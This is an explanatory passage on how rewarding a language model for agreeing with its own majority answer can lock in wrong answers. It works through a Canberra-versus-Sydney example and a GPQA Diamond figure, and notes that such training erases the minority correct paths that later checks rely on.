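With *p* at 0.4 and 11 paths, Canberra wins 25 percent of the votes, so the push is 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.25 − 0.75) = −0.12. This lowers *p*, and Canberra then wins even fewer votes. If training continues, the model will tend to end up answering Sydney every time. If *p* starts at 0.6, the push is +0.12, and the model will tend to settle on Canberra.

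Average accuracy can rise in the process, just as it did with voting. If training made Qwen2.5-7B always give its majority answer on GPQA Diamond, its single-path accuracy would rise from 34.2 percent to about 36.9 percent, even though it would fall on more than half of the questions. Real training could do better or worse, because the model uses the same parameters for every question. Rewarding careful arithmetic on one problem might help with others, but a model rewarded for naming Australia's largest city as its capital might start making the same mistake about Canada and Nigeria.

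This kind of training also removes evidence that other checks need. Before training, four in ten paths reached Canberra, so a backward check or a comparison of steps could find the correct answer among them. Once every path ends at Sydney, those checks have no correct answer to find, and a check based on agreement gives Sydney the highest possible score.
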